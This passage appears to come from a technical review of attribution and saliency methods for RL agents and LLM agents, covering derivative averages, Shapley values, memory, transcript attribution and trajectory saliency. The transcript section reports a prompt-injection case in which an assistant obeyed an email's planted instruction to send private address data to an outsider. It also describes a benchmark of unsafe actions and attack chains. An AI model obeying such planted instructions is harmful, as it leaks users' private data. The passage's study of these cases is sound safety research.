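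Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the direction. If the van's derivatives at steps 2 and 3 were 4 and 4 instead of 4 and −4, the average would still be 2.7, even though the vehicle would now turn further left at both steps.

The same problem arises in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes how researchers switched from signed averages to averages of absolute values to avoid cancellation. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes a common remedy for the lost detail, which is to plot the average absolute effect against the standard deviation of the signed effects. These are 2.7 and 3.3 for the van and 0.73 and 0.38 for free space, so the plot would show that the van's effect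 varies far more.

But neither of these numbers depends on the order of the steps. A vehicle with derivatives of 0.1, −4 and 4 would swing towards the van first and away from it afterwards. It would have the same signed average, absolute average and standard deviation as the vehicle that passes safely, so only the time series would show the difference.

Averages of derivatives also depend on the inputs' units. If blocking is measured as a percentage instead of a fraction, its absolute average falls from 2.7 to 0.027, and free space becomes the more important input. Pixels in an image share a unit, but many agents combine a camera with speed, position or distance readings. Kucherenko and Iooss work with inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, which removes the units but requires choosing a range. If free space varies by 3 metres during the episode, using that range gives a scaled average of 2.2,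 just below the van's. Using the sensor's full 10-metre range gives 7.3, well above the van's.

For a squared average, there is a theorem about what a low score means. Let $\nu_i$ be the average squared derivative, V the variance of the output, and $S_i^{\text{tot}}$ the share of that variance that involves input i, alone or in combination with others. Then, for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

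$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 V}.$$

A small $\nu_i$ therefore shows that an input is unimportant, but an unimportant input can also have a large $\nu_i$. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that in highly nonlinear models, the ranking by $\nu_i$ can be very different from the ranking by $S_i^{\text{tot}}$. The observations in an episode are neither independent nor evenly spread, so the guarantee for small $\nu_i$ doesn't carry over directly to agents.

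Averaging over a long episode also shrinks the scores of objects that matter only briefly. If the van matters for two seconds of a ten-minute drive, its average score is 300 times smaller than its score during those two seconds. Beylier and colleagues avoid this in their object-level profiles by averaging over a fixed set of frames in which every object is present.

### Why one Shapley average is always zero

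Beechey and colleagues proved that with their version of Shapley values, the signed average is zero for every input and every policy. Their method scores how much each feature of a state s contributes to the probability of an action a. When only the features in a set C are known, it uses

$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big],$$

which is the average probability of action a over all the states the agent visits that have the same values for those features, weighted by how often it visits them. The result is that

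$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[\phi_i(\tilde{\pi}^a_s)\big] = 0,$$

where $p^\pi$ gives the share of time the agent spends in each state.

To see why, imagine an observer guessing how likely the vehicle is to turn right. Knowing only that it turns right half the time, the observer guesses 50%. Learning one feature of the state raises the guess in some states and lowers it in others, but the guesses must still average 50%, because the vehicle still turns right half the time. The changes therefore average zero, whatever other features the observer already knew, and a Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes.

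Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to the efficiency property, but efficiency would only show that the sum of the features' contributions averages zero. Their proof that each feature's contribution averages zero depends on how the method fills in unknown features.

Their vehicle that follows road signs illustrates the result. It visits two junctions equally often, turning right at the first and left at the second. The direction on the sign contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so its average contribution is zero. A feature unrelated to the vehicle's turns would also average zero, so we can't use these averages to identify which features matter.

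The theorem has limits that affect how to use it:

- It concerns one fixed action. If we score whichever action the vehicle takes at each junction, the direction on the sign contributes +0.25 both times and averages 0.25.
- It concerns the agent's long-run mix of states. A single episode can have a nonzero average just because it contains an unusual mix.
- It doesn't apply to gradients. A policy that always turns the wheel 2 degrees per unit of some input has an average gradient of 2.

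The same result holds for estimates of the return, though not for Shapley values of the return itself. The result could also be used to check approximations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the Shapley values of every state, so scoring whole episodes takes much less computation. If the network's predictions for a fixed action averaged far from zero over a large sample of visited states, that would indicate an error in the approximation.

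### Showing only selected moments

A *strategy summary* is a set of short clips of an agent at important moments. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined such summaries with saliency maps and tested the effect of each on people's understanding. They measured the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's two highest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname{second\,highest}_a Q(s,a).$$

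An earlier version used the gap between the best and worst actions. It worked less well in Ms. Pac-Man, possibly because the agents rarely tried some of the nine actions and so had unreliable Q-values for them. The algorithm picks states with large gaps, skips any that look too similar to those already chosen, and shows the ten states before and after each one.

This selection relies on the agent's own estimates. If the vehicle's network had never learned to recognise parked vans, its Q-values for steering left and going straight might be almost equal just before a collision, and the summary would leave that moment out.

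Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one received rewards only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while), and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They recruited 133 people online and assigned them to four groups of 33 or 34. Each group watched clips of either randomly chosen or important states, with or without saliency maps.

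The participants had two main tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. In the second, they compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the agent with the higher game score. Huber and colleagues excluded five people from the first task and eleven from the second for not watching enough of the videos.

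| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random states | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important states | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important states | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important states raised the object score both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also improved the comparisons, but the improvement was significant only in the groups without maps (p = 0.014, compared with p = 0.18 with them).

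Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The closest result was in comparisons based on random clips (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important states, the maps raised the score for written descriptions of strategy from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Among people who saw random clips, the maps roughly halved the object score. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement (p = 0.965), so a test for harm would have given a p-value of roughly 0.04.

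The display may have been part of the problem. Some participants found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. When people in the saliency groups explained their answers in the first task, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned it. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread saliency as a sign of a good agent that was considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues also scaled the maps separately for each decision, so viewers couldn't use brightness to tell which decisions were most sensitive to the input.

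Huber and colleagues made their saliency maps with a form of relevance propagation. By randomising the network's weights, they found that the maps did not sufficiently reflect its final layers and so were not specific to the chosen action. The study is therefore stronger evidence for choosing clips well than against saliency maps in general.

A shorter version of the paper, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), suggests another reason the maps helped so little. To interpret an image classifier's map, people only have to identify the highlighted object, whereas with an agent they also have to infer how that object affects the agent's long-term behaviour.

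### Why the maps cannot explain the outcome

Per-step maps don't contain enough information to tell whether a feature affected the return. A patch of glare can shift the steering by the same amount whether or not the vehicle later recovers, and mapping every step doesn't solve this. Suppose the vehicle makes the same run on two roads. Just out of the camera's view, one road has a kerb that would guide the vehicle back after a small steering error, while the other has a ditch. Every per-step map is the same on both roads, and so is any video, plot or average made from the maps. Yet removing the glare could change the return on the road with the ditch and leave it unchanged on the road with the kerb.

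In a real example from Pong, saliency centred on the ball after the agent had hit its winning shot. The map showed what the network was responding to, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that neither paddle could affect the outcome by then.

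## Tracing an action back to earlier observations in policies with memory

Suppose the vehicle's camera records a cyclist disappearing behind the parked van. Two seconds later the cyclist is still hidden, and the vehicle brakes. No map of the current image can highlight the cyclist, because the cyclist isn't in it. To explain the braking, we need a map that also scores every pixel of every earlier frame.

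Agents need memory when a single observation doesn't reveal the whole state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) points out that a Q-value estimated from one partial observation can be arbitrarily wrong. The information an agent needs may come from much earlier. *MemJev* (2026) describes a robot controller that watches a video and must use what the video showed up to about a minute later. It succeeded 70.6% of the time when 51 to 65 seconds had passed since the video. When the researchers cleared its memory at every decision and rebuilt it from the latest eight frames, success fell to 30.6%.

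Policies use past observations in three common ways. Some receive the last few frames stacked into one input. A *transformer* receives a longer window of past observations, called its context. In both cases the past observations are inputs to the network, so the formulas for a single decision apply to each of them. A *recurrent* policy receives only the current observation and a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Those numbers hold everything the policy has kept from the past, and a map of the current frame leaves them out. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their Atari maps and ran some preliminary experiments on memory.

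### The derivative through a recurrent state

Let the hidden state be $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t)$ and the action $a_t = G(h_t)$. Record a run, then change the observation at an earlier step j slightly while holding all the other recorded observations fixed. The change first alters $h_j$, which alters $h_{j+1}$, and so on up to $h_t$ and the action. There is no other route, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial o_j} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{j+1}}{\partial h_j}\;\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial o_j}.$$

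*Backpropagation through time* computes this product of Jacobians from left to right, so one backward pass from a single action gives the derivatives for all earlier observations. If the policy also takes its previous action as input, we hold the recorded actions fixed too.

The derivative therefore describes how the braking would change if the memory of frame j were slightly different and everything recorded afterwards stayed the same. It leaves out effects through the environment: the vehicle might have braked earlier and then recorded different images.

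The number of maps also grows quickly. The ten-minute drive with 6,000 decisions had 6,000 maps at one per decision, but it would have about 18 million if each decision had a map for every frame up to that point. In practice, people map only a few decisions, or add up the scores within each frame to get a curve over time.

### Vanishing saliency

The long product of Jacobians in the middle of the formula can shrink the derivative for early observations. For example, if the hidden state is a single number with $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + o_t$, every Jacobian in the product is 0.8, so the derivative for an observation k steps back is multiplied by $0.8^k$. The table shows what remains of the derivative for this factor and two others.

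| Steps back | Factor 0.8 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 110% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 161% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 259% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 673% |

The cyclist disappeared two seconds before the agent braked, which is 20 steps at ten decisions a second. If the weight is multiplied by 0.8 at each step back, the last frame that showed the cyclist keeps about 1% of its weight and would be invisible on a map scaled to the current frame. With a factor of 1.1, the oldest frames would dominate the map.

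Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this problem in *long short-term memory* networks (LSTMs). Engineers designed LSTMs to keep information for longer than simpler recurrent networks. An LSTM has an internal cell $c_t$, and a *forget gate* $f_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old cell survives each step:

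$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t,$$

where $i_t \odot \tilde c_t$ is the new content. On the direct path from step j to step t, the signal is multiplied by $f_{j+1} f_{j+2} \cdots f_t$. A gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 82% of the signal over 20 steps, while one at 0.8 preserves 1%. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency survives. Their approximation also multiplies in two further factors at every step, which overstates the fading, because on the direct path these factors apply only once, when the network reads out the cell at the end.

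Their main test used artificial data in which they knew which inputs distinguished the classes. Each example was random noise in 100 features over 100 time steps, with a block of features shifted up for one class and down for the other. They placed the block early, midway or late in the sequence, trained networks to tell the classes apart, and measured how well each saliency map overlapped with the input. Scores run from 0 to 1, but even a perfect map would score well below 1 because the measure compares it with the input's noise as well as the block.

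| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (steps 0–30) | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle (steps 30–70) | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late (steps 70–100) | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The middle block gives better evidence than the early block that the LSTM's map fails, because the network got 98.6% of the examples right and its map still had no overlap with the only useful information. The failure looks clearest on the early block, but the network was close to guessing there. It had not learned to use the block, so a blank map may be correct.

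*Input-cell attention*, their remedy, changes what the network receives. At step t the cell gets a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, instead of the current input alone:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t,$$

where the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs up to step t, and training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The final output now has a short path to every input, so the derivative no longer has to survive a long product. When Ismail and colleagues added the mixture only at the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still faded out eventually.

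The remedy can't explain an agent that someone has already trained. It requires training a different network, which may rely on different moments.

Transformers have such short paths by design, and their attention weights, which set how strongly each past item feeds into the result, are a readily available candidate for a saliency map over time. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, using systems that predict what a user will watch next. They masked past items in groups, from the highest scores to the lowest, and correlated the scores with the predicted probability that remained. A correlation of −1 is ideal. Attention weights from one plain transformer design scored −0.95 on one dataset but +0.93 on another, where masking the items with the highest weights tended to lower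 the predicted probability least. Integrated gradients on a convolutional network scored between −0.91 and −0.97 throughout. These systems are not agents, but the result is a good reason to test attention weights before treating them as saliency.

### Unimportant or poorly measured?

A small score for an old observation can mean that the policy no longer uses it, or that the derivative is a poor measure of how the policy uses it. In the linear example with a factor of 0.8, the small score is correct, because removing an observation from 20 steps ago changes the hidden state only about 1% as much as removing the current one.

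Memory can also act as a switch instead of fading. Let $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 4o_t)$, where $o_t$ is 1 if a cyclist appears in the frame and 0 otherwise. With no cyclist, the state can rest at about −0.96. One sighting flips it to about +0.96, where it stays. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever the state is positive. Twenty steps after the sighting, the derivative of the state with respect to that observation is below $10^{-15}$, because tanh is nearly flat where its output is 0.96 and each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.17. Yet without the sighting, the state would still be −0.96 and the vehicle wouldn't brake.

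This is a worse form of the flat-function problem. Integrated gradients would recover the effect in principle, but after 20 steps nearly all of the change happens within about a millionth of the line between "no cyclist" and "cyclist". A few hundred evenly spaced gradient evaluations would almost certainly miss it.

A brain-imaging experiment by Ismail and colleagues suggests that real networks can have the same problem. They trained networks to identify which task a person was doing from recordings of brain activity that covered the task and then a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so high scores there are suspect. Yet over 70% of the top-scoring tenth of the LSTM's inputs came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the inputs that scored highest in the network with input-cell attention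 lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the LSTM was relying on earlier activity that was largely missing from the top scores in its own saliency map.

Recurrent policies aren't always biased towards recent steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten games. In one version of each game, the screen shows everything that matters, so the correct Q-values depend only on the current frame. They divided the size of each frame's gradient by the total over the episode. The first two-thirds of an episode still had a substantial share of that total for every kind of memory and every game.

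The agents really were sensitive to those old frames, so this was not another measurement error. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame, or shuffled the first few frames, the Q-values and preferred actions changed much later in the run. The scores therefore revealed a real problem with the network, but they did not show which frames the game required.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, condense the derivatives into one number, the average distance into the past weighted by the size of the derivative:

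$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where T is the last step of the window and $w_t$ is the average size of the derivatives of all later outputs with respect to observation t. They tested it on a task where the agent must repeat the observation from k steps ago. For one type of recurrent network, the number rose from 8.4 at k = 1 to 12.2 at k = 10, so it roughly followed the task but greatly overestimated the shortest lag. The same network did best at k = 1 when they rebuilt its memory from only the last two observations.

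Part of the excess arises because the formula measures every distance from the end of the window, although many of the derivatives are of earlier outputs. In a 20-step window, a perfect copier with k = 1 would score 5.4.

### Removing past events

An alternative is to remove a past observation, rerun the network over the recorded sequence, and compare the outputs. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to explain a recurrent network that detects bank fraud. It replaces events in the sequence with average values from the training data and calculates Shapley values with the events as players. The paper also considers two simpler methods, but neither scores past events individually. Freezing the hidden state and altering only the current event leaves out the past, while treating the hidden state as one extra feature gives the whole past a single score.

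Removing events one at a time can miss evidence that is repeated. If a cyclist appears in ten consecutive frames, removing any one of them may change nothing. Shapley values can still give those frames credit because they average each frame's effect over the different orders in which frames can be added, and in some of those orders the frame is added before the other nine.

The drawback is the number of event subsets, which is $2^{139}$ for the median account history of about 139 events. To reduce this, TimeSHAP splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, computes the Shapley value of each part as a whole, and merges the older events into one player if their joint score is below a threshold. At the chosen threshold of 0.025, the median fell to 14 events, and the spread of the scores across repeated runs, relative to their mean, fell from 1.71 to 0.98. However, a joint score near zero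 doesn't guarantee that the older events are unimportant, since one that raises the output by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3 would cancel, and both would be merged.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for the other 59%. In one history of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four steps earlier contributed 0.48. The change was followed by a login and a transaction, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise as a typical account takeover.

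TimeSHAP can find an important old event that a vanishing gradient would hide, and it would give the cyclist credit in the switch example. But as with any perturbation method, its scores depend on what replaces the removed observation, and an average of many camera frames is a grey blur that the policy has never received. Low scores from both a gradient method and a removal method are stronger evidence that an observation is unimportant than a low score from either alone.

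TimeSHAP explains one output at the end of a sequence, but a policy acts at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, adapts TimeSHAP to explain each intermediate output from the steps up to that point.

### When the memory is a transcript

Many recent agents are built on large language models and act by writing text, including commands to tools such as email or web search. Their memory is mostly the transcript, which consists of the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its commands and the tools' replies. These components, rather than pixels, are the natural units to score. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the log-probability of the action the agent took is a convenient attribution target.

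Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the transcript to the model one component at a time. After each component $C_i$ they calculate the log-probability of the later action a, and the component's score is the change:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email that contained a planted instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The assistant complied. The email's text had the highest score of any component.

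To find the responsible sentence within a component, they add two further scores. One is the fall in the action's log-probability when they delete the sentence. The other compares the action's log-probability given only that sentence with its log-probability given everything up to that point. Across eight transcripts, 94% of the top-scoring sentences were ones that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81% for deletion alone. These figures measure agreement with people's judgement of what probably caused the action, and the sample is small.

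The component scores depend on the order in which the components appear. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent where a late parcel is, and the agent issues a refund. Before acting, the agent retrieved a note from its memory that past refunds earned high ratings, and a tracking tool reported the delay. With only the customer's question, the probability of a refund is 0.01. In the first scenario, either the note or the report alone raises it to 0.02, and both together raise it to 0.80. In the second scenario, either one alone raises it to 0.80, and adding the other changes nothing. The table gives the scores in natural logarithms, with the memory note first and the tracking report second.

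| Method | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal in order, memory note first | 0.7 and 3.7 | 4.4 and 0 |
| Reveal in order, tracking report first | 3.7 and 0.7 | 0 and 4.4 |
| Remove one at a time | 3.7 and 3.7 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.2 and 2.2 | 2.2 and 2.2 |

The later component gets most of the credit when the agent needs both, but the earlier one gets all of it when either is enough. The refund is equally likely whichever the agent looked up first, so two transcripts with the same information can give opposite explanations. If we instead remove one component at a time, the credit doesn't depend on the order in this example, but neither component gets any when either is enough. Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging over the orders. However, they take a lot of computation for long transcripts, and some orders make little sense, such as a tool's reply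 before the command that produced it.

### A benchmark of long transcripts

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these two simple approaches on 1,351 transcripts from three existing test suites. In 409 of them, the behaviour to explain was an action that served the user's task; in 532 it was an unsafe action, and in 410 it was a refusal. The longest had 97 components.

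Each transcript has a label for one primary cause. Some unsafe ones also have labels for an *attack chain*, the steps through which a hostile influence spread, and an *execution chain*, the steps that carried out the unsafe action. Language models helped write the labels. Automatic checks confirmed, for example, that each cause came before its effect, and a language model reviewed the content. Chen and colleagues also report human verification. However, they didn't test the labeled causes by rerunning the agents without them, so a method can lose points for a correct answer if the label is wrong.

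The first task is to rank the primary cause above all other components. The table shows how often each method succeeded, both overall and in the harder cases where at least one other component came between the cause and the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Reveal in order | Remove one at a time | Reveal in order, cause further back | Remove one at a time, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served the task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
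| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% | 12.7% | 44.6% |

Over all transcripts, removal found the primary cause 53.7% of the time and revealing in order found it 36.9% of the time. Actions serving the task were the easiest of the three kinds to explain with revealing in order but the hardest with removal, so Chen and colleagues' claim that they are consistently easier to explain holds only for revealing in order. Both methods were right in all 117 task-serving cases with an adjacent cause, but this isn't impressive because the only other candidate was the system's standing instructions.

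Both methods did worse in every category as distance increased, even though no hidden state was fading. This is probably because later components repeat or build on earlier ones. If the shop's agent writes "past refunds went well, so I will offer one" before acting, deleting the original memory note may barely change the probability of the refund, because the agent's sentence is still in the transcript.

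The results on the second task, recovering the chains, fit this explanation. Averaged over the three test suites, removal placed 77% of the execution-chain components among its top three but only 23% of the attack-chain components. Revealing in order placed 42% of the execution-chain components and 37% of the attack-chain components there. Removal is good at finding the steps that led directly to the action, but it tends to miss the earlier steps that led to those, because the recorded transcript still contains everything the agent wrote in response to those earlier steps.

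## How sensitive a whole trajectory is to one observation

Every score so far is computed on a fixed recording, where changing one observation does not affect later ones. *Trajectory saliency* is the derivative of a quantity measured over the episode with respect to one observation, allowing all later states and actions to change in response. It therefore includes how a patch of glare affects where the vehicle goes and what its camera records next.

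### Working backwards from the end of the run

Let $x_t$ be the state at step t (in earlier formulas, x was a network's input). The sensors turn the state into an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, and the environment produces the next state:

$$o_t = h(x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t).$$

The attribution target can be any quantity of the form

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, a_t) + \Phi(x_{T+1}),$$

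where r is the reward at each step, with any discounting included, and Φ scores the final state. Setting Φ to zero gives the return. Setting r to zero gives a target such as the vehicle's final position.

Suppose a small error enters the observation at step t while the vehicle and the road stay where they are. The error can reach J only by changing the action, so trajectory saliency is the effect of the action on J times the effect of the observation on the action:

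$$\frac{dJ}{do_t} = g_t\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t}, \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t} + \lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}.$$

The factors are:

- $\partial \pi/\partial o_t$ is the per-step saliency, or how far the action moves when the observation changes.
- $\partial r/\partial a_t$ is the action's immediate effect on the reward, such as a penalty for sharp steering.
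- $\partial f/\partial a_t$ is how far the action moves the next state. On sheet ice it is close to zero, so turning the wheel barely matters, and neither does the glare that turned it.
- $\lambda_{t+1}$ is how much J changes if the next state shifts slightly and everything after it responds.

Only λ depends on the rest of the run, and we can calculate it by starting at the end and working backwards:

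$$\lambda_{T+1} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_{T+1}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_t} + \lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} + g_t\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}.$$

Each of the three terms is one way a shift in the state can change J. The shift can change the reward immediately. It can carry over into the next state, since a vehicle that is 10 cm too far left tends to stay there. It can also change the observation and therefore the action, which is the feedback.

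Control theorists call λ the *adjoint* or *co-state*. In *Learn for Variation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this recursion to train a drone that collects data from users on the ground. They differentiate with respect to the policy's weights, but the same backward pass produces $g_t$ at every step. Multiplying $g_t$ by $\partial \pi/\partial o_t$ gives the trajectory saliency of every observation in the run.

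If we delete the feedback term from the recursion, we get the sensitivity with *later actions frozen*. The vehicle then replays its recorded steering angles, whatever the camera shows.

For a policy without memory, a frame's trajectory map only rescales or combines its per-step maps. If the action is one number, such as a steering angle, then $g_t$ is also one number, and the trajectory map is the per-step map multiplied by it. This keeps the pattern but changes the brightness and possibly the sign. It also changes how frames compare with each other. If the action has several components, $g_t$ has one entry for each and determines how to combine their maps, so we don't have to choose how to weigh a degree of steering against a unit of throttle. If the policy has memory, the observation can also affect later actions directly through that memory, which adds the memory Jacobians to the chain.

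### A vehicle in its lane and a reversing trailer

Let x be the vehicle's distance to the left of the lane's centre, in metres. Each action moves it sideways, and the controller corrects half of the distance it measures:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,o_t.$$

The vehicle starts in the centre and makes four decisions. At step 1 the sensor wrongly reports that it is 1 metre too far left. The controller moves it 0.5 metres to the right, so x is −0.5. The sensor is then correct again, and the next three decisions bring x to −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625. If the vehicle had instead replayed its recorded actions, which were all zero, for those three steps, it would have stayed at −0.5.

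The backward recursion gives the same answers, covering all four steps in one pass. The target is the final position, so the last λ is 1. Each step back multiplies λ by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the sum of the carry-over (1) and the feedback (−0.5).

For comparison, consider a driver-assistance controller that keeps a trailer straight while it reverses. Let x be the trailer's angle in degrees. A reversing trailer tends to fold up, and this controller is too weak to stop it:

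$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -0.3\,o_t.$$

Each step back now multiplies λ by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The table shows how strongly a sensor error at each step affects the final state. It leaves out the signs because all the effects are negative.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane: per-step saliency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lane: later actions frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
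| Lane: with feedback | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Trailer: per-step saliency | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trailer: later actions frozen | 1.013 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Trailer: with feedback | 0.518 | 0.432 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

Per-step saliency is constant in both systems. But in the lane, the last observation affects the whole trajectory eight times as much as the first, while with the trailer the first observation has the largest effect. Holding the later actions fixed ranks the trailer's observations correctly but roughly doubles the estimated effect of the first one, because it leaves out the later corrections, and even a weak controller removes some of the error.

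In general, if the state multiplies by c at each step and the controller applies a correction of −k times the observation, the effect of an error at step t on the final state is

$$-k\,(c - k)^{T-t} \ \text{ with feedback}, \qquad -k\,c^{\,T-t} \ \text{ with later actions frozen}.$$

A more responsive controller can therefore have a brighter saliency map at each step but an outcome that is less sensitive to the first observation. In the lane example, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 increases saliency to 0.9 at every step but reduces the first observation's effect on the outcome from 0.0625 to 0.0009.

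How the steps rank in importance also depends on the target. Suppose the vehicle starts 1 metre to the left, and the return is minus the sum of its squared distances from the centre after each decision. The effects of the four observations on the return are then 0.66, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.06. The first observation now matters most, although the vehicle and controller are the same. This is because an early correction improves every later reward. The effects are positive because a slightly larger reading would bring the vehicle back faster.

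### Disturbing the sensor and disturbing the state

Glare can make the vehicle appear too far left without moving it, while a gust of wind pushes it left. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that changing the pixels of an Atari game doesn't move any object in the game. The effect of a gust also depends on when it arrives. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the case where the state changes after the agent has chosen its action but before the action takes effect. The agent then can't respond until the next step.

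The table gives the signed effects on the final state for a disturbance of one unit.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane: sensor error | −0.0625 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Lane: shift after the reading | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lane: shift before the reading | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Trailer: sensor error | −0.518 | −0.432 | −0.36 | −0.3 |
| Trailer: shift after the reading | 2.592 | 2.16 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
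| Trailer: shift before the reading | 2.074 | 1.728 | 1.44 | 1.2 |

A shift before the reading is equivalent to a shift after it plus an equal sensor error, so its row is the sum of the other two. In the lane, a sensor error and a real shift before the reading have effects of equal size in opposite directions. With the trailer, the real shift has four times the effect of the sensor error.

It is easy to compute the wrong derivative by accident. Many simulated agents receive the state itself as their observation, and software that differentiates J with respect to the state at step t returns $\lambda_t$, the effect of shifting the state before the agent observes it. To get the effect of shifting only the sensor reading, we have to add a variable equal to zero to the observation before it enters the policy, and differentiate J with respect to that variable.

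### Where the derivatives come from

The most direct source is a *differentiable simulator*, a program that computes the next state and its derivatives with respect to the current state and action. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (Anand, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for differentiating through a run: the actions must be continuous, the policy, dynamics and reward must be differentiable, and the distribution of any random noise must not depend on the quantity we are varying. Their method also applies the chain rule forwards, carrying the sensitivities of states and actions from each step to the next. This gives the effect of one disturbance on every later state, whereas applying the chain rule backwards gives the effect of every observation on one target.

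With camera images, the feedback term takes a lot of computation because it needs $\partial h/\partial x$, the derivative of every pixel with respect to the vehicle's position. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (You, Liu and Abraham, 2025) avoids this calculation by leaving out every term that passes through the rendered image. The paper proves that training with the remaining gradient is equivalent to improving a fixed sequence of actions and then teaching the policy to imitate the result. Policies trained this way learned faster and reached higher returns than those of the other methods tested. A simulated humanoid learned to run using image input after four hours of training on one graphics card.

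A shortcut that works for training can still give the wrong explanation. Cutting the path from state to observation removes the feedback term, so any saliency calculated this way treats later actions as fixed. In the lane example, the saliency at step 1 would be 0.5 instead of 0.0625. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same cut at their flow sensors in *Closed-loop policy optimisation for cylinder wake control via differentiable simulation*. Their controller removed 99.6% of the lift fluctuations behind a cylinder after only eight updates, but calculating trajectory saliency with their program would require restoring the path from state to observation.

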